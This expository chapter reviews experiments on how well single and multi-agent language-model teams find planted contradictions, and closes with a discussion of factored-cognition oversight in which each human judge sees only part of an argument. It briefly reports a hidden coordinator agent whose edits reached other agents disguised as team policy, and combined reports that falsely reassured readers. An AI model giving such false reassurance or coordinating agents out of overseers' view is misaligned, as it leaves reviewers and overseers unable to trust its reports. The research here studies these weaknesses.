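The most direct test of divided review is an experiment by Fukui, a psychiatrist who studies groups of language models. The earlier example of five reviewers who share eight sections comes from this experiment.

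### One reviewer or five

The experiment used four documents: a prospectus for an investment fund, a software licence and joint development agreement, and two specifications, one for a clinical platform and one for cloud infrastructure. Fukui planted four contradictions in each document, sixteen in total, and put the two conflicting statements in sections far apart. Fukui also used a version of each document without the planted contradictions to count false alarms.

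One contradiction in the software agreement concerns the indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses of the other party. One section caps the indemnity at 200%, but a distant section says that no cap applies to data breaches. A company that read only the first section would think it knew the most it could owe. Contracts often include such exceptions on purpose, so a reviewer could notice both clauses and still not call them a contradiction. Another conflict is harder to explain as deliberate, because one clause sends all disputes to arbitration in Singapore and another gives the Tokyo District Court exclusive jurisdiction over termination.

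In one condition, a single model read the whole document and wrote a review. In the other, five copies of the same model each reviewed a fixed, non-overlapping set of sections, and the system combined their findings into one report. Claude Haiku 4.5 then used an answer key to judge whether the report identified each planted contradiction. Fukui tested nine models, one of them with and without extended reasoning, for a total of ten configurations. Each percentage for contradictions found is based on about 160 chances to find one.

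| Configuration | Found by one reviewer | Found by five | Cliff depth ratio | False alarms by five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.4% | 5.6% | 92.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 2.5% | 96.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.2% | 5.6% | 91.5% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.5% | 13.8% | 82.3% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with reasoning | 76.9% | 26.2% | 65.9% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 1.2% | 98.3% | 3.1% |
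| Grok-4 | 78.8% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4% | 1.9% | 97.1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.9% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Nine of the ten configurations found 62% to 79% of the contradictions when one copy read the whole document, but only 0% to 26% when five copies divided it. The tenth, Llama 3.3, found almost none even with one copy, so dividing the document could not lower its score much.

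Fukui's cliff depth ratio is the share of a model's own detection rate that it loses when the document is divided:

$$\text{CDR} = 1 - \frac{\text{detection rate of five reviewers}}{\text{detection rate of one reviewer}}.$$

For Opus 4.7 with reasoning, the configuration with the smallest loss, this is $1 - 26.2/76.9 = 65.9\%$, so it lost about two thirds of what it could find alone.

### What the design made inevitable

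Much of this drop follows from the design. If the cap and the exception go to different reviewers who can't communicate, even perfect reviewers would score 0%, apart from lucky guesses such as remarking that other sections may contain exceptions. Fukui emphasises that the drop occurs with models from every provider, but a strict partition would almost certainly cause a drop with any model.

The detection rates of the single reviewers are a real finding, because they could have been anywhere between 0% and 100%. The tone of the combined reports is also a real finding. In the runs that Fukui quotes, the reviews missed all four contradictions and ended by expressing satisfaction with the work, without warning that no reviewer had compared the sections. Fukui tried to count how often this happens, but the automated judge was unreliable. Depending on the prompt, only 17% to 50% of the reports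 it flagged for false reassurance contained any. However often it happens, a system could avoid the problem with little effort by listing in its report which sections a single reviewer had read together.

The 26% for Opus 4.7 with reasoning is more puzzling than the 66% loss, because the five reviewers should have found almost nothing if the partition had been strict.

### Wrong labels, shortened reports and a group conversation

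The reviewers' assignments named the wrong sections of the four new documents because Fukui had reused labels from earlier software written for a different document. After finding the error in a check before submission, Fukui decided in advance how to interpret a rerun, corrected the assignments for two of the documents and retested Opus 4.7 without reasoning. The single reviewer found 70 of 80 contradictions (87.5%) and the five reviewers found 12 (15.0%). The wrong labels therefore don't explain the drop, at least for this model and these two documents.

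The five reviewers found 5% of the contradictions in the prospectus but 25% in the clinical specification. Fukui attributes the difference to the new assignments, which can put both halves of a contradiction into one reviewer's share. But according to the same account, a check before the rerun confirmed that every contradiction was split between reviewers. This is hard to reconcile with Fukui's explanation, so the 25% remains unexplained.

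A second problem is that the judge received only the first 8,000 characters of each report, roughly 1,300 words, so any contradiction mentioned after that point counted as missed. A report that combines five reviews may well be longer than a single review, in which case the limit makes the drop look larger than it was.

The more serious doubt is whether the five reviewers were separate. Fukui writes that no reviewer knew of the others, but the agents in the quoted transcripts talk as a group. In one run, copies of Grok-4 discuss power imbalances in their team and wonder whether an absent member called Emma will speak. In another, an agent running on Opus 4.7 privately notes what sections 3, 8 and 11 of the contract show when read together. It couldn't have made that comparison from its own share of the document unless other agents had told it about theirs.

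An earlier experiment probably explains this. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, put five agents with names and personalities into a shared conversation. In one version, four of them knew each other but didn't know that the fifth, Emma, was coordinating them. Her edits reached them as updates to team policy. The later experiment reused at least part of this software, and Emma's absence fits her role as the hidden coordinator.

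If so, the five reviewers differed from the single one both in having only part of the document each and in being in a long conversation. The conversation could have helped them by letting them share facts about their sections, which might explain the 26%. It could also have distracted them. The Grok-4 run ended with the reviewers discussing the group's politics instead of the contract. Separating these effects would require a group that has the same conversation but whose members can all read the whole contract.

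The earlier experiment offers a rough comparison. One paragraph of its document contradicted itself by requiring a system to process incoming data in under a second and also to hold all of it for a batch run every 24 hours. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents found the contradiction in 99.2% of 125 runs, whether they had an open leader, a hidden coordinator or no leader. The scoring relied on keywords, some of which also appeared in reviews of clean documents, so the true rate may be lower. Even so, conversation doesn't seem to stop this model from finding a contradiction when both halves are in one place. In the later experiment, the same model found 5.6% of the contradictions between distant sections.

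The earlier experiment did not establish the collapse, although Fukui cites it as having already done so for one company's models. It had no single-reviewer condition and no contradiction between distant sections, and detection was nearly perfect. The evidence for the collapse comes from the later experiment and its partial rerun. They make it very likely that dividing a document this way makes reviewers miss most contradictions between sections, as the design implies, but they don't show how much the conversation contributed to the loss or to the detection that remained.

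### Sensitivity and reporting threshold

A reviewer can find more contradictions either by getting better at telling real ones from harmless differences or by reporting more suspicions. Reporting more suspicions also produces more false alarms.

Signal-detection theory calls the ability to tell the two apart *sensitivity* and the amount of evidence needed before reporting the *criterion*, or reporting threshold. Both come from the hit rate $H$, the share of real contradictions reported, and the false-alarm rate $F$:

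$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means more readiness to report. For the five copies of Opus 4.7 with reasoning, after a small standard correction, $z(H)$ is −0.63 and $z(F)$ is −1.29, which gives a sensitivity $d'$ of 0.66 and a threshold $c$ of 0.96.

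False alarms became more common across Anthropic's models, from 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 to 9.4% for Opus 4.7 with reasoning. Fukui describes these figures as shares of 24 reviews of clean documents, but 9.4% of 24 is about 2.25, which is not a whole number of reviews. The percentages fit a total of 96, of which nine false alarms make 9.4%, because each review counts four times, once for each contradiction absent from the clean version.

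The number of reviews with at least one false alarm was 1, 1, 3, 4 and 6 out of 24, in the order of the table, a rise from 4% to 25%. This count is more relevant to someone deciding whether a warning about a sound contract can be ignored. It is also a better basis for a statistical test, since four results from one review aren't independent. The difference between the first and last configurations could plausibly be chance ($p = 0.097$), but the trend across all five is stronger evidence of a rise ($p = 0.011$). The five configurations from other providers produced only three false alarms in 480 results, compared with 21 in 480 for Anthropic's, but they also found almost no contradictions.

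Fukui attributes the trend to Anthropic's alignment training and calls it iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. On this interpretation, stronger training lowered the reporting threshold, which increased both detections and false alarms.

This is Fukui's interpretation, and the experiment doesn't test it. Fukui neither measured nor varied the strength of alignment training, but used the order of the models as a proxy for it. The models also differ in size and general ability. The last step in the series only turns on reasoning in the same model, Opus 4.7, yet it accounts for more than a third of the fall in the threshold from 1.86 to 0.96.

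The claim also requires sensitivity to stay about the same, but it went from 0.59 to 0.25, 0.12, 0.42 and 0.66. These values are very imprecise, since one more false alarm would have lowered Sonnet 4.5's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.38. The newer configurations did report more, but it is unclear why, or whether they also became better at telling real contradictions from false ones.

Fukui also argues that Opus 4.7 sometimes noticed the contradictions but failed to treat them as important. The evidence is a private note that the software agreement was "mutual on the surface and ran one direction underneath". That note is about fairness, and a contract can favour one side in every clause without contradicting itself, so it doesn't show that the agent had identified any of the four planted conflicts.

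### How much a reader of the whole document finds

Fukui's single reviewers, excluding Llama, missed between a fifth and two fifths of the contradictions even though they could see everything. Earlier models did worse. ContraDoc, a 2023 dataset, contains 449 documents with one inconsistent sentence each and 442 without any. The documents average only about 38 sentences. *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 did only slightly better than chance on such material and that trained annotators also missed many of the contradictions.

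A correct verdict that a document contradicts itself is of little use if the reviewer points to the wrong sentence. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, therefore separate the two steps:

$$\text{share located} = \text{share of bad documents flagged} \times \text{share of those with the right sentence named}.$$

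A model that flags 80% of the inconsistent documents and names the right sentence in 75% of those has located 60% of the inconsistencies. A model could score well on this measure by naming every sentence, so the researchers also measure what share of the named sentences are inconsistent. Their method asks a model to name inconsistent sentences, deletes those sentences, and asks again about the rest until the model finds nothing more. A final call to the model then removes weak candidates. With GPT-4o and a Llama model, this method located inconsistent sentences better than the other prompting methods they tried.

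Human reviewers also miss many errors. Mantravadi and colleagues planted contradictions in synthetic legal documents, and human evaluators noticed only 43% of them. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese. For errors that require reasoning, such as conflicting clauses or wrong calculations, people found 44%, and about 85% of their reports were correct. GPT-4o flagged errors much more readily. It found 57%, but only 28% of its reports were correct. Some of the other 72% were real errors, because the scoring also counted a report as wrong if it gave a real error the wrong label.

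Current models do far better on short documents when given a precise checklist. Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, had models check 300 synthetic credit memos of about 1,100 words against six requirements. One memo states a monthly income of NT$23,200 but uses NT$46,900 in its calculations. In a single call, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 99.4% of the defects and raised no false alarms on the 1,136 checks where nothing was wrong. The result is similar for explicit contradictions planted in stories, where a recent model also misses almost none when told what to look for.

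Longer documents and vaguer instructions make the task harder. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 research papers and asked AI systems for ordinary peer reviews. The best system, which used the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4, wrote four reviews of each paper. Together, these reviews caught more than 70% of the contradictions involving a main claim, but the rate fell for less central claims. A contradiction in an implementation detail can still matter, for instance to someone who wants to repeat the experiment.

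The system did much worse on real errors. When it reviewed papers that their authors had withdrawn, it raised a problem similar to the stated reason for withdrawal in 26% of cases and matched it exactly in 16%. Many of these papers were in mathematics or theoretical physics, where an error can be a subtle gap in a proof, so the difference between planted and real errors doesn't fully explain the drop. But planted contradictions may also be easier to notice, since human raters in a small audit found that 34% of the planted passages didn't fit well with the sentences around them.

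Different readers of the same document also find different things. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), several configurations of language models found 18 genuine contradictions in real privacy policies, 15 of which were found by only one configuration. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that GPT-5 found five contradictions in research papers that a human evaluator had missed, but also misread or invented two. Every model missed an inconsistency about which mice the researchers had used. Reading the whole document at once is much better than reading it in parts for finding contradictions between sections, but it can still miss some.

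### Dividing the checks or the topics

Reviewers can divide the work while each still has the full text. In Liu's experiment, three agents each took two of the six requirements, and all of them had the whole memo. The agents didn't communicate.

| Model | Defects found by one agent | By three | False alarms by one agent | By three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.3% | 73.3% | 16.0% | 25.4% |
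| Qwen3.5 27B | 79.2% | 83.4% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.5% | 87.7% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

In Liu's results, detection rose or stayed about the same. This suggests that the loss in Fukui's experiment came from withholding text and not from using several agents, though the memos are much shorter than Fukui's documents. False alarms also rose, and overall accuracy changed by at most two percentage points when Liu gave both kinds of error equal weight. A lower reporting threshold would produce this pattern, although Liu doesn't consider that explanation established.

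Some of the false alarms came from agents that hadn't been given the requirements other agents were checking. For example, a Sonnet 5.5 agent checking the stated income flagged a sentence that added a housing allowance, because the allowance was covered by a different requirement. When Liu gave each agent the other four requirements as background, Sonnet 5.5's false-alarm rate fell from 1.3% to 0.3%.

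Dividing the checks may not be worth the extra tokens. The team used more than twice as many tokens as one agent. Liu also ran the single agent three times, using about three times as many tokens as one run, and accepted any defect reported at least once. With Haiku 5.5, the three runs found 92.9% of the defects with a false-alarm rate of 2.9%, compared with 87.7% and 2.5% for the team.

Documents that are too long or intricate for one reader to check for every possible conflict can be divided by topic, so that related passages go to the same reviewer wherever they appear. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, tried this on the OpenAI Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The document contains real inconsistencies rather than planted ones.

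In one case, a user pastes in broken code and asks for explanatory comments, with only code in the reply. The model can't follow both the rule to leave everything else in the text unchanged and the rule, in another section, that code should normally run without syntax errors.

Xie and colleagues extracted 405 rules, which form more than 80,000 pairs. They sorted the rules into 45 topics and then into 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules. All the rules in a group had the same level of authority, because the document already settles conflicts between levels. Claude Opus 5 examined each group together with the passages needed to interpret it. To report an inconsistency, it had to describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that the rest of the document didn't resolve the conflict. Two people then checked every report.

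| How the document was divided | Evidence required | Reported | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document, one prompt | No | 16 | 0 |
| Whole document, coding agent | No | 9 | 0 |
| By section, original text | Yes | 10 | 1 |
| By section, extracted rules | Yes | 8 | 1 |
| By topic | No | 221 | 3 |
| By topic | Yes | 13 | 5 |

Both reviews by section confirmed only one inconsistency, the same one each time, between two rules in a single section. They missed the conflict about broken code and other conflicts between rules far apart in the document. The reviews by topic found those conflicts with the same model and the same number of attempts, so the difference came from how the document was divided. The numbers are small, and the five confirmed inconsistencies don't give a detection rate because nobody knows how many the document contains.

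The evidence requirement mainly reduced false alarms. Without it, the model filed 221 reports and found three real inconsistencies. Most of the false reports described conflicts that an exception or example elsewhere in the document resolved, much as a deliberate exception can explain an uncapped indemnity. The whole-document reviews made the same mistake, but they also lacked the evidence requirement, so their score of zero doesn't show that reading everything at once is worse than reading by topic.

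If sorting by topic puts the rule about unchanged text and the rule about working code in different groups, no reviewer has both, and the reviewers miss the conflict just as they would in a review by section. Xie and colleagues had several agents propose the topics and assign the rules, and dropped any topic on which the agents disagreed too much. They also merged small groups using links between topics, such as shared examples and cross-references. This process revealed the code conflict because it gave the same reviewer rules about two different subjects, editing and output format.

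## Partial readers who share their notes

Sorting a document by topic gives related passages to the same reviewer, but only if the sorting is right. Reviewers could instead tell each other what they have read. Two people who each have half of a contradiction will miss it if they don't share notes, as Fukui's experiment illustrates. One of them only has to mention the right sentence to the other, but neither knows which sentence that is.

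### Twenty contradictions in a software manual

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a test for this called Contradiction Audit, described in the Meta paper *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*. They cut the documentation of 16 software projects, including the Linux kernel and PyTorch, into passages of about 1,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 picked pairs of passages on the same subject and rewrote a few sentences in one of them so that the two contradicted each other. Four more calls to GPT-5.6 had to agree that the edited passage read naturally, didn't contradict itself and conflicted with its partner. They also rejected edits that a model could spot from background knowledge of the software alone. Each project got 20 contradictions, half within one file and half between files.

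One of them is in the documentation of SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The original page says `x in A`, which tests whether x belongs to the set A, works whenever SymPy can compute the answer. The edited page says it always produces an error, even when the answer would be easy to compute.

The 20 contradictions take up 40 passages, and the researchers add unrelated passages to make the test harder. Level x4 has 160 passages in total and level x8 has 320. At x8, the passages form 51,040 pairs, and only one pair in 2,552 is a planted contradiction, so comparing pairs one by one is impractical. Searching by subject takes much less work. An agent that has just read about errors in SymPy sets can look for other passages that mention set membership and read only those.

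Every agent in this test can fetch any passage or search the whole text for exact words, and none is assigned particular passages. The agents are still partial readers, because each fetches one passage at a time and has at most 250 actions, too few to get through all 320 passages. The software also keeps only an agent's three most recent steps in full and replaces the rest with a summary of at most 1,024 tokens, so the agent soon loses the exact wording of what it has read.

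### Publish, search and visit

The agents share notes through a system called ScaleMAS, which adds three operations to their ordinary tools. An agent can *publish* a message that states what it did, what it found, how it got there and which passages or earlier messages it relied on. In this test, the first two parts together can't exceed 256 tokens. Nobody can edit or delete a published message. An agent can *search* by describing what it is looking for, and it gets at most eight matching messages. It can also *visit* up to eight specific messages by naming them, such as those cited in a search result. Each operation returns a limited amount of text, even if a hundred agents are writing.

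The ranking of search results depends on wording and on citations. A new message starts with a weight $s$ of 0, and each later message that cites it raises the weight to

$$s + 0.3(1 - s).$$

The weight also shrinks by 2% at every step of the run. The search adds the weight to a score for matching words, which is 1 for the best match. A message with two recent citations has a weight of about 0.51, so it can outrank an uncited message that matches the query twice as well. A message that shares no words with the query never appears in the results.

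In one example from the Docker documentation, one passage says that the installer shrank some files from 960 MB to 400 MB, and an edited passage says from 960 MB to 720 MB. One agent noted the first figure in its first message, at step 2. At step 218, another agent read the edited passage, used its sentence to search the store, and got that note as the top result. It then fetched the original passage and filed the contradiction. Three of the four agents listed the contradiction in their final answers, while an agent working alone missed it. Qi and colleagues chose their cases partly because a lone agent had failed, so this one may not be typical.

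### Scores and what they count

| Model | Level | 1 agent | 8 agents | 16 agents | 128 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-5-Sonnet | x8 | 10.6% | 57.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | x4 | 4.1% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 50.9% |

Eight Claude agents found an average of 11 to 12 of the 20 contradictions, compared with about two for a single agent. The much smaller Qwen model needed 128 agents to find half of them at the easier level.

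Two other ways of communicating did badly with Qwen, with neither exceeding 7% at any group size. In the debate method, every agent reads what all the others have produced. In a system called DeLM, all agents read from and write to a shared context. Qi and colleagues blame the amount of reading, which grows with the group.

The scoring is generous. A group gets credit for a contradiction if any agent reports a pair that includes the edited passage, even if the other passage is wrong, and false reports aren't penalized. Some leniency is reasonable because real documentation probably contains contradictions that nobody planted, but it lets a group raise its score just by reporting more. At x8, a random pair has a 2/320 chance of including a given edited passage, so 100 different random pairs would be expected to score about 47%. The agents weren't guessing at random. They were supposed to list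 only pairs they were confident about, and ScaleMAS rejects a published contradiction unless it quotes both passages word for word. Still, the score doesn't show how many false reports a person would have to check.

Some of the improvement also comes from having more readers, whether or not they communicate. In one comparison at x4, four Qwen agents found 32 of the 320 contradictions in all 16 projects (10.0%) with the shared store, 26 (8.1%) with no store, and 21 (6.6%) when each could search only its own notes. The agents therefore found only six more contradictions with the shared store than with no store.

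The way messages are ranked may matter more in larger groups. With eight agents, the score fell from 23.1% to 9.7% when the researchers ranked messages by wording alone, even though the agents could still read each other's notes. The size of this drop is hard to explain, because a contradiction counts only once however many agents list it. Perhaps citations push conflicts that one agent has already filed to the top of the results, so the others move on to new material, as instructed.

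### Facts that never come up

In other experiments, agents exchange many messages and still reach the wrong answer. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests this with HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions. The facts that every agent has point to a wrong option, and the facts that rule it out are scattered among the agents, usually four. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

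In one task, four agents must choose where to send people during an evacuation. West City is across a bridge, East Town is through a tunnel, and North Hill has a driveway and walking trails. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the trails, which makes North Hill look bad. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a large fire is blocking the truck. The danger at the bridge, like a cross-section defect, becomes clear only when someone combines two facts that look harmless separately.

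Across 15 models, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussing such tasks, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1%. Human groups have a similar weakness. *Consilience* (2026), which treats the same problem in language models, cites a meta-analysis in which groups spent more of their discussion on facts that everyone had, and were less likely to find the right answer when the facts were scattered.

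To find out where the agents went wrong, Li and colleagues made each of them disclose everything it knew in the first round. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. The agents could combine the facts well enough once they had shared them. Adding a secretary to summarise the discussion after each round raised accuracy only to 24.1%, presumably because a summary can't include facts that no agent has mentioned.

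Full disclosure is practical when each agent has a handful of facts. With 320 passages, every agent would have to read everything, and the work would no longer be divided. A lighter procedure did nearly as well. Over two rounds, each agent contributed one or two relevant facts and a reason the favourite option might be wrong, then weighed the evidence before voting. GPT-4.1 reached 80.0% this way. Document reviewers could do the same, but they have no list of options to help them judge which of their facts are relevant.

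More capable models may need less help. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, split the facts of 32 puzzles evenly between two copies of a model. A single copy with all the facts could usually solve these puzzles. The weakest of 11 models lost about half of their solo success, and more capable models lost steadily less. HiddenBench found no such reliable trend. One possible reason for the difference is that the instructions in *The Collaboration Tax* state that each agent has only part of the information, which prompts a capable model to request the rest. The best single predictor of the size of the loss was whether an agent wrote out the facts from both sides in one message before answering.

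### Data that arrives and answers that don't

In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that require calculation, such as finding the largest number, counting words or sorting a list. They divided the data equally among 2 to 100 agents, which could message each other individually, broadcast to everyone or write to shared files. The study covers 30 tasks and 1,620 runs with three open models. On average, 36.9% of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents submitted the right answer, compared with 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next.

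On the simplest tasks, 88.0% of DeepSeek agents came close to the right answer but only 62.0% got it exactly. Liu and colleagues take this gap as evidence that agents had nearly all the information and failed to combine it. However, an agent that was missing another agent's number could also come close. Liu and colleagues' classification of about 300 runs is more informative. In 112 runs, agents answered before they had heard from enough of the others. For example, one agent in a group of 100 contacted only 28 others and answered 208 instead of 114. In 86 runs, agents had all the data but calculated wrongly, and in 90, they ended up with different answers. The agents therefore failed partly because they lacked information and partly because they made poor use of what they had.

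A single reader also does worse when there is a lot of data. On the simplest tasks, one GPT-OSS agent given all the data succeeded 96.7% of the time with two agents' worth but only 20.0% with a hundred agents' worth. The groups scored 82.0% and 10.0% at those sizes, and also did worse than the single agent at every size in between.

Shared files did worse than direct messages with all three models. ScaleMAS also gives agents a shared place to write, but its search returns only a few relevant notes at a time. That may be why it works better, although finding contradictions is also easier to succeed at, because only one agent has to make the match. Liu and colleagues count a run as fully successful only if every agent has the right answer.

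### What reaches the lead agent

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, traced how contradictions disappear when a lead agent assigns documents to workers and writes the report from their findings. They planted 73 conflicts in the documents for 11 legal reviews by changing a number, such as a company's revenue, in some places but not others. The agents had to write an ordinary report on the risks and were not told to look for planted conflicts. Three recent models did each review twice under each arrangement, at about the same cost.

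| Arrangement | Agents read both numbers | Both numbers reached the lead | Report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Lead may use workers | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Lead must use workers and can't read the documents | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

With mandatory delegation, the agents together read more but reported fewer conflicts. When the workers had between them read both conflicting numbers, they passed on both only 35.2% of the time. When different workers had the two numbers, their reports left out at least one 73% of the time. A worker that reads that revenue was 40 million has no reason to put it in a summary of risks unless it knows that another document gives a different figure.

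Even when both numbers reached the lead, it often failed to connect them. It flagged 52 of 72 conflicts when one worker had supplied both numbers, but only 6 of 35 when they came from different workers. A worker with both numbers could notice the conflict and point it out, which explains part of the difference. But the low rate for separate reports suggests that passing on the facts isn't enough. The lead still has to spot a conflict across several reports that no worker has mentioned. An agent in ScaleMAS has an easier task because it starts with one claim and searches for others about the same thing.

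The best arrangement let the lead read the documents itself. With each of the two GPT models, the workers' reports contained both numbers in only one of 146 cases, so the lead must have done nearly all the useful reading, and the gain can't have come from sharing notes. With Haiku 5.5, the successor to Claude Haiku 4.5, workers contributed much more, and detection rose from 15.8% to 30.1%.

The lead also has to give the workers the information they need. In *PerspectiveGap*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave models 110 sets of roles and pieces of information and asked them to decide what each role needs. On average, 33 models got an entire set exactly right 17.2% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 62.0% of the time. The test is strict because it also counts giving a role too much as a failure, though extra context would often be harmless in a consistency review. Omissions are more worrying,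 and models left the shared background out of reviewers' instructions in 17% to 45% of cases, depending on the arrangement of roles. A reviewer of the ferry study who doesn't know that the city asked about commuters has no reason to object to a section about tourists.

### Claims instead of verdicts

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) includes a small example of what a useful message contains. Four agents received four words each and had to work out how often "delta" occurred in total. The right answer was 5. Before training, one agent miscounted its own words, the agents repeated their counts without listing the words, and all four answered 18. After training, an agent with two deltas reported zero but also listed its words: "delta, delta, beta, epsilon". A teammate recounted them and corrected the number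 to two, and all four agents answered 5.

The training used a simpler task, in which agents choose the best option from a table of ratings and each agent knows only some of the ratings. It rewards a message for making the right option $y^*$ more probable, given what each agent $i$ then knows, $K_i$. The measure is the team's total surprisal,

$$\Phi = -\sum_i \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i).$$

A rating that raises the probability of the right option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners is worth two bits. Repeating something everyone knows is worth nothing. The researchers can calculate this only because they know the whole table. Nobody can work out in advance how much a sentence in section 2 will be worth to the reader of section 7.

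The effect on other tasks was modest. With Qwen3-8B, the share of agents that listed all their data on tasks from Silo-Bench rose from 55.3% to 65.4%, and the score rose from 63.5% to 68.9%. Training that rewarded only the team's final answer produced nearly the same score, 68.3%. The new method had a clearer advantage on HiddenBench, with 75.0% against 67.3%.

A good note includes the subject, the value, any conditions and the place in the document, so that another reader can check the wording. For the ferry study, the reviewer of section 2 could write "Seats per boat: 120 (section 2)", and anyone who finds 180 in section 7 would see the conflict. "The capacity figures are consistent" is no shorter, and though it may be correct about section 2, it gives the reviewer of section 7 nothing to compare.

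A note also has to use words that another reader will search for. Contradiction Audit makes this easier than it would often be in practice, because it looked for pairs of passages that share at least two uncommon terms. If section 7 mentions "180 fares per crossing" and never uses the word "seats", a word-matching search could miss the note about section 2. Reviewers could agree on labels such as "passenger capacity" beforehand, but only for the quantities they expect to matter. As with a writer's record of facts, notes can't help if nobody thought the detail worth recording.

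Dropped commitments are harder to find this way, and none of these experiments planted any. A reader who finds a suspicious figure can search for other figures, but when a promised comparison with a bus route is missing, there is no passage to start from. Someone would have to go through the recorded promises and search for each one. If a search for buses finds only the promise in section 1, the comparison may be missing from the report or only from the notes.

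## Oversight by people who each see only a part

Some proposals for supervising AI give each overseer only a small question and the context needed to answer it, whereas an agent that searches a software manual for contradictions can open any passage. Supporters of these proposals see the isolation as an advantage because short tasks are easier to judge and to turn into training data.

### Fifteen minutes and a hundred helpers

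*Factored Cognition*, by Ought, the research organisation that ran most of the early experiments, explains the idea with a thought experiment. In it, you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and you can pass up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also gets 15 minutes, but works so fast that you have its answer at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If each copy can also pass tasks to 100 more copies, you have 10,100 helpers and about 2,500 hours of thinking, although nobody thinks for more than 15 minutes.

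In practice, a model would take the place of the copies. Paul Christiano's proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, works in rounds. A person $H$ answers many small questions, and a model $A_0$ learns to imitate the answers. The person then takes on harder questions with several copies of $A_0$ as helpers, which is the amplification. A new model learns to imitate the whole team, which is the distillation, and the next round starts with that model:

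$$A_{k+1} \approx \text{Amplify}(H, A_k).$$

Each round adds a level to the imaginary tree of helpers. With two helpers per person, 99 rounds would correspond to a tree of about $10^{30}$ people if the models imitated people perfectly.

The tasks have to be small partly because developers need training data, and they can record thousands of people working for ten minutes but not for ten years. They also can't always wait for results. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* gives the example of an AI that makes long-term economic decisions. It takes years to find out whether these were good, so someone has to judge them in advance, which is hard if the AI is more capable than the judge. Proponents hope that a judge with a team of helpers can keep up with the AI, and that a system built from small, readable steps will keep doing what people want.

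All this depends on factored cognition working well enough. If hard problems can't be split into small tasks, the resulting system may be trustworthy but weak, and developers will be tempted to train AI in some other way.

### What the combining judge has to see

Suppose the claims $s_1$ to $s_n$ support a conclusion $s$. The full argument has one more part, the statement that these claims are enough:

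$$s_{n+1} = \text{“}s_1, \dots, s_n \text{ together imply } s\text{”}.$$

Anyone who rejects $s$ must reject at least one of these $n+1$ statements. If separate judges correctly establish that all of them are true, $s$ is also true.

In the ferry study, let $s$ be the claim "the line will cover its costs", supported by one claim from each of sections 1 to 7. Claim $s_2$ is that the boat has 120 seats, and $s_7$ is that a full crossing brings in 180 fares. Only the judge of $s_8$, the combining step, sees both claims.

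Even that judge can follow the instructions perfectly and still approve the argument. The judge has to decide whether the seven claims would establish the conclusion if they were all true. In standard logic, contradictory claims imply everything, so the correct answer is yes. The judge must therefore also check whether the claims can all be true together. This check is redundant in theory, because true claims never contradict each other, but in practice nothing else gives anyone a reason to compare 120 with 180.

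Like the notes that reviewers share, the claims have to include the actual figures. If $s_2$ is "the boat is big enough for weekday demand", the combining judge has no number to compare. But passing every figure and assumption up the tree would recreate the long document that the method is meant to avoid.

Probability estimates can also conflict. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example with four specialist models. Each estimated the probability that the largest stock market launch by an American AI startup in 2026 would come from one particular sector. The four sectors covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 2.50 because no model was shown the other three questions.

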